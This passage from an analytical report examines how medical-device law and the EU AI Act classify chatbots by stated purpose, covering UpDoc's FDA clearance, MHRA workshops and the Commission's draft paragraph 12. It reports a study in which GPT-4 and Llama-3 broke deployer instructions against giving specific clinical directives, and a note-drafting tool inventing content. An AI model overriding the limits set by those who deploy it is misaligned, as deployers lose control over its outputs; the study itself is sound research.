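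Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik want the European Commission to presume that software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and produces personalised guidance, unless someone demonstrates otherwise. A disclaimer alone would probably not be enough to rebut that presumption.

### UpDoc's narrow route through FDA

A company can also accept that its chatbot is a medical device and keep the purpose narrow. UpDoc sells an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA posted the app's clearance on 23 December 2025, and the company announced it in June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). UpDoc describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients interact directly with a large language model.

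A doctor prescribes the app and sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. The patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The law firm Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same instruction.

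UpDoc used the 510(k) procedure, a formal kind of analogy in which the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. UpDoc chose d-Nav, an earlier insulin management system with the same purpose, users and settings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the supported insulins and a plan for future changes as differences. It does not use the words "language model", and it calls the part that talks to patients the "Conversation Service". The app is officially classified under an old regulation for calculators that predict lung function, even though it manages insulin.

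| | UpDoc | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes | Help with understanding health information, and not diagnosis or treatment |
| Role of the language model | Conducts the conversation | Writes the answer |
| Evidence for FDA before launch | Equivalence to d-Nav, usability studies, software tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity | None required |
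| Later changes | Six kinds allowed under a plan FDA authorised | No FDA plan |

UpDoc had to show that patients and doctors could carry out the critical tasks safely, and that its software met its specifications. It also had to commit to testing every planned change and keeping the dosing logic fixed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Health with a framework informed by physicians, but it chose the framework itself and didn't need a regulator to accept the results.

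FDA's summary of UpDoc's clearance marks clinical studies as "not applicable", so the clearance is not evidence that patients using the app have better-controlled diabetes. The summary also contains no figures on how often the language model makes errors in recognizing or interpreting what a patient says. Keeping the model out of the dose calculation doesn't remove every risk it creates, because a fixed algorithm gives the wrong dose if it receives the wrong glucose reading.

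Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each product they bring to FDA. The 510(k) procedure could make that easier, because each cleared product can serve as the comparison for the next.

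## How a system's abilities outgrow its stated purpose

When FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app, it also authorised a plan listing the kinds of change the company may make later. A company that sells a general chatbot needs no such plan. It can replace the underlying language model without changing the product's instructions or advertising. The new model may handle tasks that the old one could not, and people then start using the product for those tasks. This is one form of scope expansion, in which a product starts to do things outside its intended purpose, or people start to use it for them. The product's legal category can stay the same throughout, because it depends mainly on what the maker says.

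### The gap between stated and actual uses

Four sets of tasks help to describe the problem:

- S: the uses the maker states
- C: the tasks the system can do at a given time
- U: the uses people actually make of it at that time
- R: the regulated uses, meaning those that would make the product a medical device if the maker stated them

The gap, G, contains every actual use that is regulated but not stated:

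G = (U ∩ R) \ S

The symbol ∩ means the uses that are in both U and R, and \ removes any that are also in S. The table applies this to an imaginary writing assistant whose maker switches to a stronger model in June without changing any of the documents.

| Task | Stated? | Regulated? | January | December | In the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes | No | Does it well, many users | Does it well, many users | No |
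| Suggest a cause for someone's symptoms | No | Yes | Does it badly, few users | Does it well, many users | In both months |
| Interpret someone's blood test | No | Yes | Can't do it, no users | Does it well, many users | By December |
| Read a heart trace | No | Yes | Can't do it, no users | Does it well, no users | No |

The formula does not include ability (C). By December the assistant can read heart traces, but nobody asks it to, so that ability adds nothing to the gap. Ability still matters because it attracts users. People also ask for things a system does badly, as they did in January when they asked about their symptoms. Those are probably the most dangerous uses in the gap.

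Gaps of this kind are older than AI, since doctors already use authorised devices outside their labels. Language models widen the gap because of the data they are trained on. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) point out in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* that these models learn from more diverse and often much larger datasets than the machine-learning systems that hospitals have used for years. A company that wants only a writing assistant therefore gets one that also has some medical ability, and many of the people who discover that ability are not clinicians.

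The gap can also change while the software and its users stay the same. If a regulator removes a use from R, the gap shrinks but nobody is any safer. Officials can also interpret S more broadly. Martin and Peile urge this for ChatGPT Health, arguing that its purpose already includes diagnosis from symptoms. If officials agree, the product becomes a medical device and its maker may have to produce evidence.

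### More errors from a more accurate model

A better model can make more mistakes in total even if it makes fewer per answer. In a hypothetical example, the writing assistant handles a million conversations a day and its maker upgrades the model twice.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses the maker states | None | None | None |
| Daily conversations about a person's own diagnosis or test results | 20,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
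| Share of those answers that are seriously wrong | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Seriously wrong answers per day | 2,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |

The error rate falls to a fifth of what it was, but medical use grows more than sevenfold, so the number of seriously wrong answers rises by half. Someone who checked a hundred of the third model's answers would find about two bad ones and might well feel reassured.

The third model also gives 147,000 sound answers a day, compared with 18,000 from the first. Some of those users would otherwise have asked nobody or found a worse answer elsewhere, so a wider gap does not prove net harm. It means that people are using the model for medical questions more, without anyone outside the company having examined whether the good outweighs the harm.

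### A stronger model behind the same product

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis that uses an "orchestrator" to coordinate a simulated panel of clinical experts. Medical AI models usually receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), but MAI-DxO decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order.

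In the test described in *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system gets a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. When it asks a question or orders a medical test, a second program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record, or makes up a realistic result if the record has none. Once the system commits to a diagnosis, a third program scores it against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

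MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, without specialist teams, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

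Microsoft built MAI-DxO to diagnose, so it is not an example of scope expansion. Microsoft also invites comparison with clinicians, which chatbot companies usually avoid. Nori and colleagues liken the procedure to the way a clinician works up a real case, and the company announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). These descriptions would make it hard for Microsoft to argue to a regulator that the system resembles a textbook.

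The study matters for other products because researchers can run its published test with any language model. The default is GPT-5, which OpenAI built for general use. The model and the orchestrator scored 83% together, so an ordinary chatbot may score lower. But some of the skill presumably comes from the model, and a writing assistant built on the same model would have that part of the skill even if the company didn't intend it.

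The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to find out how well existing device rules apply to their products. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), MHRA concludes that a product built on a language model can change significantly "through model behaviour alone" and, without active safeguards, may begin to do things outside its intended purpose.

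### Added features

Makers also deliberately add to what a product does, one feature at a time. On 5 February 2026, MHRA brought together people from industry, the National Health Service, universities and patient groups to discuss two products near a legal boundary. MHRA published their views in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which it says is not its official policy.

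Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool. The company plans to have Nu explain users' blood test results, which, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*, patients often struggle to interpret accurately. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary once it began interpreting a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it could. They could not say exactly where the boundary lies. For instance, they found it unclear whether telling someone that they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, is a direct diagnosis.

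TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes and letters. Its maker certifies it as a Class I device, the lowest class, so no outside body checks how the maker monitors it after sale. That classification is disputed. A draft that records what the patient said about chest pain is documentation. If the software moved the chest pain to the top and added a likely cause, it would be helping the doctor decide, and its class could rise. Participants noted that connecting TORTUS more closely to electronic health records could make its errors more severe, so a new feature can raise the risk without adding a medical task.

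Whether advice counts as medical can depend on who receives it. Participants regarded advice to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice for most people, but thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

They also thought the model's phrasing mattered, because "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and does not suggest a medical product, while "You have this disease" probably makes the software a device. Yet they thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough when the software gives definitive answers, and wanted its classification to depend on its actual functions and risks. These views are hard to reconcile, because "may" is itself a disclaimer, and a maker can have the model add it to every answer. A user who reads that they may have bowel cancer has learned nearly as much as one who reads that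 they have it, and doctors hedge their early diagnoses too.

A maker could hedge with the word "may" to keep a product outside the medical device rules, but the hedge would not get the product a lower risk class once it qualified as a device. According to MHRA's summary of the existing rules, even an "indicative diagnosis" may count as direct diagnosis if the device is for lay users.

### Users' habits

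A product can stop fitting its category because people come to treat it differently. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that researchers have begun to describe language models less as health textbooks and more as tools that may influence clinical decisions. The public increasingly uses general models for health decisions despite the models' disclaimers. Clinicians increasingly do so too, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

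EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The list is based on the judgement of engineers, clinicians and safety analysts rather than a count of injuries, so it is better evidence that experts expect harm than of how much harm has occurred.

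Chatbots have become less likely to include disclaimers when they answer medical questions. Researchers who tested several generations of models found a disclaimer in 26% of answers in 2022 and 1% in 2025, according to EMARKETER. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so some answers without one may still have urged caution. But a company can keep the disclaimer in its terms of service after its chatbot stops giving one in the conversation, which is the part people read.

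When a system performs well, people may review its output less carefully. Clinicians are supposed to check every note TORTUS drafts, but workshop participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors who keep finding the notes accurate gradually stop checking them. The maker still describes the output as a draft for review, but in practice it becomes the record. MHRA concluded more generally from the programme that human oversight may be inadequate if a maker treats it as a fixed control.

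### Output the maker does not control

A maker can try to keep a product in its regulatory category by telling the model what not to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They told each model that it was decision support software outside FDA's device rules, and that to stay outside them it must support a health professional without giving specific directives, especially in an emergency.

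In each of five clinical settings, the researchers gave the model a question about preventive care and then an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. A final message appealed for help on behalf of an inexperienced doctor. The researchers ran each setting five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of answers that contained the kind of specific recommendation that would make the software a device.

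| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without the examples | 100% | 52% |
| Appeal for help, without the examples | 80% | 36% |
| Appeal for help, with the examples | 68% | 76% |

Llama-3's zero for preventive care reflects only its final answers. In a few cases it began a specific recommendation, then replaced it with a refusal. The examples made no overall difference in emergencies. After the appeal, they seemed to help with GPT-4 and have the opposite effect with Llama-3, though with 25 answers in each group, some of that could be chance.

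The instructions failed most often in emergencies, and most of those answers would probably still count as device output under FDA's 2026 guidance. But both models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions. Weissman and colleagues also acknowledge that other ways of instructing the models might have worked better.

The models broke their instructions, but all their recommendations were clinically appropriate. Some, such as intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, were suitable only for trained clinicians, but a bystander could carry out others, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that had followed its instructions might have withheld sound advice from someone beside a dying person. Weissman and colleagues point out that the FDA has no category for software that helps bystanders.

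The team also changed how it described the result. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), an earlier version, called these answers "noncompliant" and wrote of violating FDA's requirements. The 2025 version calls them "device-like" and judges them whether or not anyone intended or permitted the use. The later wording is more accurate because no company was selling either model for this purpose, so the answers broke no device rule.

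TORTUS has measured the same problem in a product that clinicians use. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company reports that 2.9% of the text chunks in real clinical notes strayed outside the intended purpose. A safeguard that looks for invented content cut this to 1.3%, a reduction of about 55%. In virtual tests, the same safeguard cut the rate from 2.2% to 0.3%, a reduction of about 86%. A regulator who saw only the virtual tests would therefore have overestimated how well the safeguard works on real notes. TORTUS ran all these tests on its own product.

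Such drift may not change a system's legal category. The case study report treats invented or missing content as a safety risk that the maker should manage through controls and monitoring. Only outputs that the maker designs to prioritise information or support decisions may extend the intended purpose. This is sensible as law, since a thermometer that gives wrong readings is a faulty thermometer, not a new kind of device. But the distinction may make no difference to a patient. If TORTUS invents a sentence about suspected angina, the doctor who reads it may order the same tests as if the software had been built to suggest diagnoses.

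### The proposed Disqualification Statement

Participants at the February workshop suggested that makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a medical device and how they keep its functions from gradually expanding. MHRA would not enforce these statements, because products that are not medical devices are outside its remit.

Hospitals and journalists could compare a statement like this with the product's behaviour. If Numan wrote that Nu does not interpret blood tests, for example, anyone could check by asking it to interpret one. But the maker would choose the wording and no authority would check it, so the statement could easily become a longer disclaimer. Requiring the maker to report how often people use the product for medical purposes would be more useful, since lay users may not notice when a product is being used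 beyond its stated purpose. Participants hoped that outside clinicians and the health system would act as "smoke detectors".

Participants put more faith in technical limits, such as restricting a product to a fixed set of uses or disabling diagnostic output. But a user whose wellness coach refuses to discuss a blood test can paste the result into a general chatbot, which may have no such limits. Participants therefore strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would close much of the gap, but people who can't easily see a doctor would lose a source of help. It would also require a definition of medical advice, and participants had found it difficult to decide whether even recommending a daily walk counts.

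### Risk management without a fixed purpose

The problem remains even when a maker accepts that its product is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker has to define the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimate the risks, reduce them, and monitor the product after sale. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this process "forward-walking" because every step depends on the purpose defined at the start. It argues that a language model has no purpose fixed enough to start from, even after its developer has adapted it for medicine.

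One hypothetical example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's records, then types a question. The maker intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer, as the maker planned. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it also answers that question, distinguishing between several lung diseases that the maker may never have tested it on.

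Suppose the maker then discovers that the tool sometimes invents symptoms of pneumonia and goes on to misdiagnose a collection of pus around the lung. To estimate the risk, the maker needs to know how likely the error is and how much harm it does, but both depend on what doctors ask. Assuming the worst case makes the whole tool look unacceptable, while giving the error a low severity may mean missing a real danger. Further training can discourage false statements that reviewers recognise, but here the description of pneumonia may be correct and not apply to the patient. The training may also make the tool better at questions about other lung diseases, which widens the range of uses the maker has to assess.

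Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers "walk backward", starting with what the model can do in a general kind of task, such as answering questions, and finding out which uses follow from that. A maker would work out which questions the tool can handle and how doctors need to phrase them, and record which risks remain after each attempt to reduce them. Only then would it settle the intended purpose. The same four steps of risk management would apply. For the lung tool, the maker might discover the abscess questions in testing, and either collect evidence for them or block them before sale.

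Onitiu and colleagues write that a doctor's question can introduce a new intended use, but in law it creates only an unplanned use, which the maker should have considered as foreseeable misuse. They also worry that the model will learn new tasks after sale. A maker can prevent much of this by freezing the model, so that it adapts only within a conversation. Even then, a maker can't list in advance everything a doctor might type. This central difficulty affects only makers who admit to a medical purpose.

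### The case for purpose-based rules

Rules based on purpose are predictable because a company can compare its documents with the legal definition before launch and tell roughly which duties apply. If the category depended on ability, a supplier's update or a stranger's new way of questioning the system could suddenly turn a writing assistant into a medical device. The company might have changed nothing and have no clinical evidence to offer.

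Rules based on ability could also cover every general tool, since even a spreadsheet can calculate an insulin dose. By 2024, GPT-4 could give appropriate advice about a cardiac arrest, so a rule based only on what software can do would probably have covered most general chatbots by then, including one sold solely for writing computer code. Regulators would have to examine thousands of products that few people use for medicine, or exempt most of them, probably by asking what they are for.

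A stated purpose also gives testers something specific to test. A laboratory can measure how often a tool finds lung cancer in a defined group of patients, but there is no obvious pass mark for "medicine in general". Weissman and colleagues raise the idea of authorising language models for "generalized" decision support, but concede that nobody knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of such broad systems. Microsoft's test covers a wide range of difficult cases, but it can't measure what happens to patients. Even Onitiu and colleagues, who doubt that a maker can begin with a fixed purpose, want the maker to settle on one by the end.

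These are good reasons not to regulate by ability alone, but weaker reasons to rely only on the maker's words. The predictability mostly benefits the company, which writes the documents, and does little for a patient who can't tell why one of two similar chatbots has passed an outside review and the other hasn't. The objection about general tools also concerns C, everything a system can do, whereas the gap contains only what people actually use it for. Few people diagnose themselves with a spreadsheet, and its maker may never know about those who do. A chatbot company may well be able to see from its own records that a large share of conversations are about symptoms. A rule that counted widespread use known to the maker could cover the chatbot but not the spreadsheet, though lawmakers would have to decide how much use is enough.

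## General-purpose systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their providers state, so a chatbot sold as a general assistant is hard to classify. It can attempt to mark exams or assess asylum claims even if its provider never mentions those uses. Lawmakers argued over such systems while writing the Act. In May 2026, the European Commission proposed interpreting the Act so that a broadly marketed system would be high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses.

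### The two routes to high risk

Article 6(1) covers products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices, and the safety components of those products. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives the example of software that times the closing of lift doors. The software may be a safety component because a fault could injure someone. A smart thermostat is probably not one if its failure would only make a room cold or increase a bill.

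The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. Many companies took this to mean that the rules didn't apply if they could assess their own product without a notified body. The European Commission interprets the requirement more broadly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's test is whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", which can include products assessed by their own maker if the maker has to apply harmonised standards. The law firm thinks this goes further than a plain reading of the Act, and the firm seems right, since a maker checking its own product is not a third party.

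Article 6(1) seldom affects a general chatbot, which would first have to qualify as a medical device or some other regulated product.

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It applies only to the specific uses listed under each area, which include triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance but not answering the public's questions about their symptoms.

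In the European Commission's view, the outcome at this stage depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Its examples from courts and elections include programs that it would treat differently even though they could all run on the same language model.

| System | Within Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that tells voters where and when to vote, on behalf of election authorities | No | It gives politically neutral information |
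| A chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate | Yes | Its purpose includes influencing how people vote |
| A chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and documents to visitors | No | It does not help a judge decide anything |
| An assistant that suggests to a judge how precedents apply to a case | Yes | It helps apply the law to facts |

Companies have found even narrow systems hard to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 AI systems under the proposals then on the table. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are out of date because lawmakers later changed the text and settled the exception in Article 6(3).

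### How the Article 6(3) exception works

A provider can keep a system with an Annex III use out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions. The European Commission would read all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The table gives examples from its draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
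| Improving finished human work | Polishing the style of a judgment | Replacing a finished plan with a substantially different one |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Checking completed decisions on benefits for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the case |

A provider that meets a condition doesn't also have to show that its system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain and says there is no separate test for it. But the system that checks benefits decisions would lose the exception if it also evaluated the officials who made them, because systems that profile people don't qualify. A provider that deliberately misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk duties can face penalties.

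Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify a system for the exception from high-risk status. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what a system is for, and it treats human oversight as one of the duties of a high-risk system. Human involvement helps the provider only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or only refines finished work. In the United States, by contrast, software that advises doctors can escape the medical device rules partly because the doctor can check the basis for its advice.

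For AI used in courts, the Commission relies on a comparison with search engines. A system that finds cases by keyword or general area of law "should be regarded as a search engine" and does not help the judge interpret anything, but one that selects precedents by analysing the facts of the judge's case is high-risk. The EU's highest court made much the same distinction for medical software in *Snitem*.

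In one conversation, a judge might ask a general chatbot to find a statute, then paste in the facts and ask who should win. The exception depends on the task being narrow, so it is of little use to a provider that advertises a tool for everything. That provider has to argue instead that its system has no Annex III purpose.

### OpenAI's argument about GPT-3

In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper about the proposed Act. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model at the time. In the same passage, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, it acknowledged that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. On this view, a system becomes high-risk only when someone puts it to a high-risk use.

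Perrigo (2023) revealed the paper to the public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an article for TIME. Microsoft and Google had already made similar arguments, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). They wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that explicitly set out to apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose systems. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all had an obvious interest in that result, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it.

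OpenAI also told officials that it limited misuse by releasing products with basic capabilities and strict restrictions, then slowly expanding them. That is a sensible way to discover problems early, but it also means the company plans for a product's abilities to grow after release. One Commission official was unimpressed by a meeting with the company and complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like", according to the International Business Times.

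Others wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems directly. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on a version that would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. In March 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators proposed their own duties. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reports that a company would have counted as the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modified a general-purpose AI before distributing or using it.

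The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, gave the fullest reply to the companies in April 2023. It argued that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because the smaller companies that build on their models would then be responsible for flaws from training that they have neither the access nor the resources to fix.

By then ChatGPT had changed the debate. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reports that the text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 included amendments OpenAI had proposed. That text was Parliament's position for the final negotiations, so it doesn't show that OpenAI got what it wanted in the final law. OpenAI's influence would also be hard to separate from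 that of Microsoft and Google.

The final Act was a compromise. As OpenAI had wanted, a system is not high-risk merely because it is general-purpose. But a separate chapter, in force since August 2025, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with more for models above a threshold of training computation. OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act*, for example, says that the company publishes summaries of the content used to train its models. These duties apply however the model is used, but they don't include the assessment that a provider of exam-marking software would have to carry out.

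### The electric motor comparison

The companies' position is often summed up as "regulate the application, not the technology". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found the Google Brain research team, illustrated it with an analogy in 2024 while opposing an AI safety bill in California. He wrote that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. He argued that if lawmakers made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, the manufacturers would either close or build motors too small to be very useful.

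The comparison assumes that the company building the final product can control the risk better than the company supplying a component. The company that builds a dialysis machine knows that patients' lives will depend on it and can test it accordingly, while the manufacturer of its motor may not know who bought the motor. The comparison fits a language model quite well when one company sells access to the model and another uses it to build, say, a tool for marking exams, because the second company chooses the task, the pupils and the safeguards.

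The motor analogy fits a finished chatbot much less well. A company has to build a motor into a dialysis machine before it can treat patients, but a teacher can make a chatbot mark exams by typing one sentence. If the law regulates only the company that builds an application, no company has any duties in the teacher's case, because none built one.

The chatbot's provider also keeps control that a motor manufacturer loses once the motor is sold. It usually runs the model on its own servers, can often see what people ask for, and can quickly block a request or change the answers. Even a company that builds its own application depends on the model's developer. Unlike a blender maker, which can measure a motor's speed and heat, the company can't inspect the model's training data, and the developer may replace the model after the company has tested it. Motors also have to meet electrical safety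 standards before they go into a blender, so the comparison allows for rules on the component too.

Ng's comparison therefore supports attaching the heaviest duties to particular uses, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that offers the public one product for all of them, because that company is selling the applications as well as the motor.

### Paragraph 12, step by step

The Commission addressed such companies in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, which it published more than three months after its deadline, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. Paragraph 12 sets out how to find the intended purpose of a system with many uses. As the European Commission describes it, the test runs roughly as follows:

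1. Collect what the provider tells people about the system. This includes the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising, sales material and technical documentation.
2. See whether any of it presents the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions.
3. If so, see whether the provider consistently limits the system's application or excludes high-risk uses. If it doesn't, those uses become part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk.
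4. Apply this especially to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
5. Give no effect to a mere statement that high-risk uses are excluded if the provider's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote them.

Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the material. One careless sales brochure could therefore undo a carefully written contract.

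Annex III covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes, which includes scoring exams. A company that sells a chatbot to schools could market it in two ways.

| Material | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | An assistant for everything a school does | Help with lesson plans and letters to parents |
| Demonstration video | The chatbot grades a stack of essays | The chatbot plans a history lesson |
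| Terms of service | "Not for high-risk uses" | No marking, admissions decisions or exam monitoring |
| Technical documentation | How closely its grades match teachers' grades | Tests of lesson plans and letters, with the same exclusions |
| Result under paragraph 12 | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |

In the first version, the chatbot is clearly high-risk because the video promotes a use that the terms exclude. If the company deleted the video and the figures on grading but changed nothing else, the chatbot would probably stay high-risk, because the home page would still offer help with everything and a vague line in the terms is hardly a concrete limit. To avoid that classification, the company would have to narrow the home page or name the excluded uses there and everywhere else it describes the chatbot.

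The two versions would grade an essay equally well. Teachers who used the second one for marking would be acting outside its intended purpose, and its provider would have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Paragraph 12 stops a company from advertising a product for everything while excluding the risky uses in small print, but a company that describes its product consistently can still leave a large gap between the stated uses and the actual ones.

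Most providers would probably respond by writing better exclusions. A company whose chatbot counted as high-risk for every listed use would have to manage the risks of credit scoring, exam marking and asylum decisions, which few would attempt. OpenAI's help page already lists practices that the Act bans, such as using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion, and refers customers to its usage policies. Paragraph 12 would require providers to be similarly clear about uses that are legal but high-risk, and to keep their advertising consistent with what they exclude.

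### Whether paragraph 12 fits the Act

A provider could challenge paragraph 12 because the Act defines intended purpose by the use the provider specifies. Failing to exclude a use is different from specifying it. Two paragraphs earlier, the European Commission writes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but it then uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose includes.

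These passages can be reconciled if foreseeability matters only when the provider has left the purpose open. A company that advertises an assistant for every task in a school has arguably specified marking as a purpose, since marking is one of those tasks. The argument is weaker against a company that merely describes its chatbot as versatile. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission writes that a system for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed person.

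Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to ask for changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke mostly criticised the wider reading of third-party assessment, and also warned that the Article 6(3) exception could be narrower than many providers expect. It did not object to paragraph 12. It said that customers provide a check on providers that the Act doesn't, because they won't buy a system if they disagree with its classification. A school or bank that might inherit legal duties has good reason to read the provider's documents carefully.

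The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December, so the wording of paragraph 12 could still change. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need to record its reasons.

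### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 comes close to what Microsoft and Google had asked for. It can move the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk or substantially modifies one. The duties can also move if the company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

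The third situation is the important one for chatbots. If an education company buys access to the second version of the school chatbot, adds a marking scheme and sells the result to exam boards, it has given the chatbot a new purpose that is on the Annex III list. The company therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role.

Article 25 normally requires the original provider to give the new provider information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusions that protect a chatbot company under paragraph 12 can therefore free it from helping the customer that takes over its duties. This makes the AI Now Institute's objection more pressing, because the education company may have to document a system whose training it knows little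 about. The separate duties on general-purpose models help somewhat, because providers of those models must give information to companies that build on them.

Article 25 is less clear about cases where nobody builds a new product. A teacher who pastes thirty essays into the chatbot and asks for grades is using it for a high-risk purpose. But it is not obvious that she has modified its intended purpose, since the chatbot's documentation still excludes marking. If her school tells all its teachers to do the same, with a standard prompt and a shared marking scheme, the case for treating the school as a provider is much stronger.

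If ordinary use of a chatbot to grade exams counts as modifying it, a small village school could acquire the duties of a software manufacturer. If it doesn't, the school can have the chatbot grade every exam without anyone having to show that the grades are reliable. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when use counts as modification.

### AI agents

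An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing many of them itself and often operating other software. This makes agents harder to classify by stated purpose, because the person instructing an agent may not know which steps it will take.

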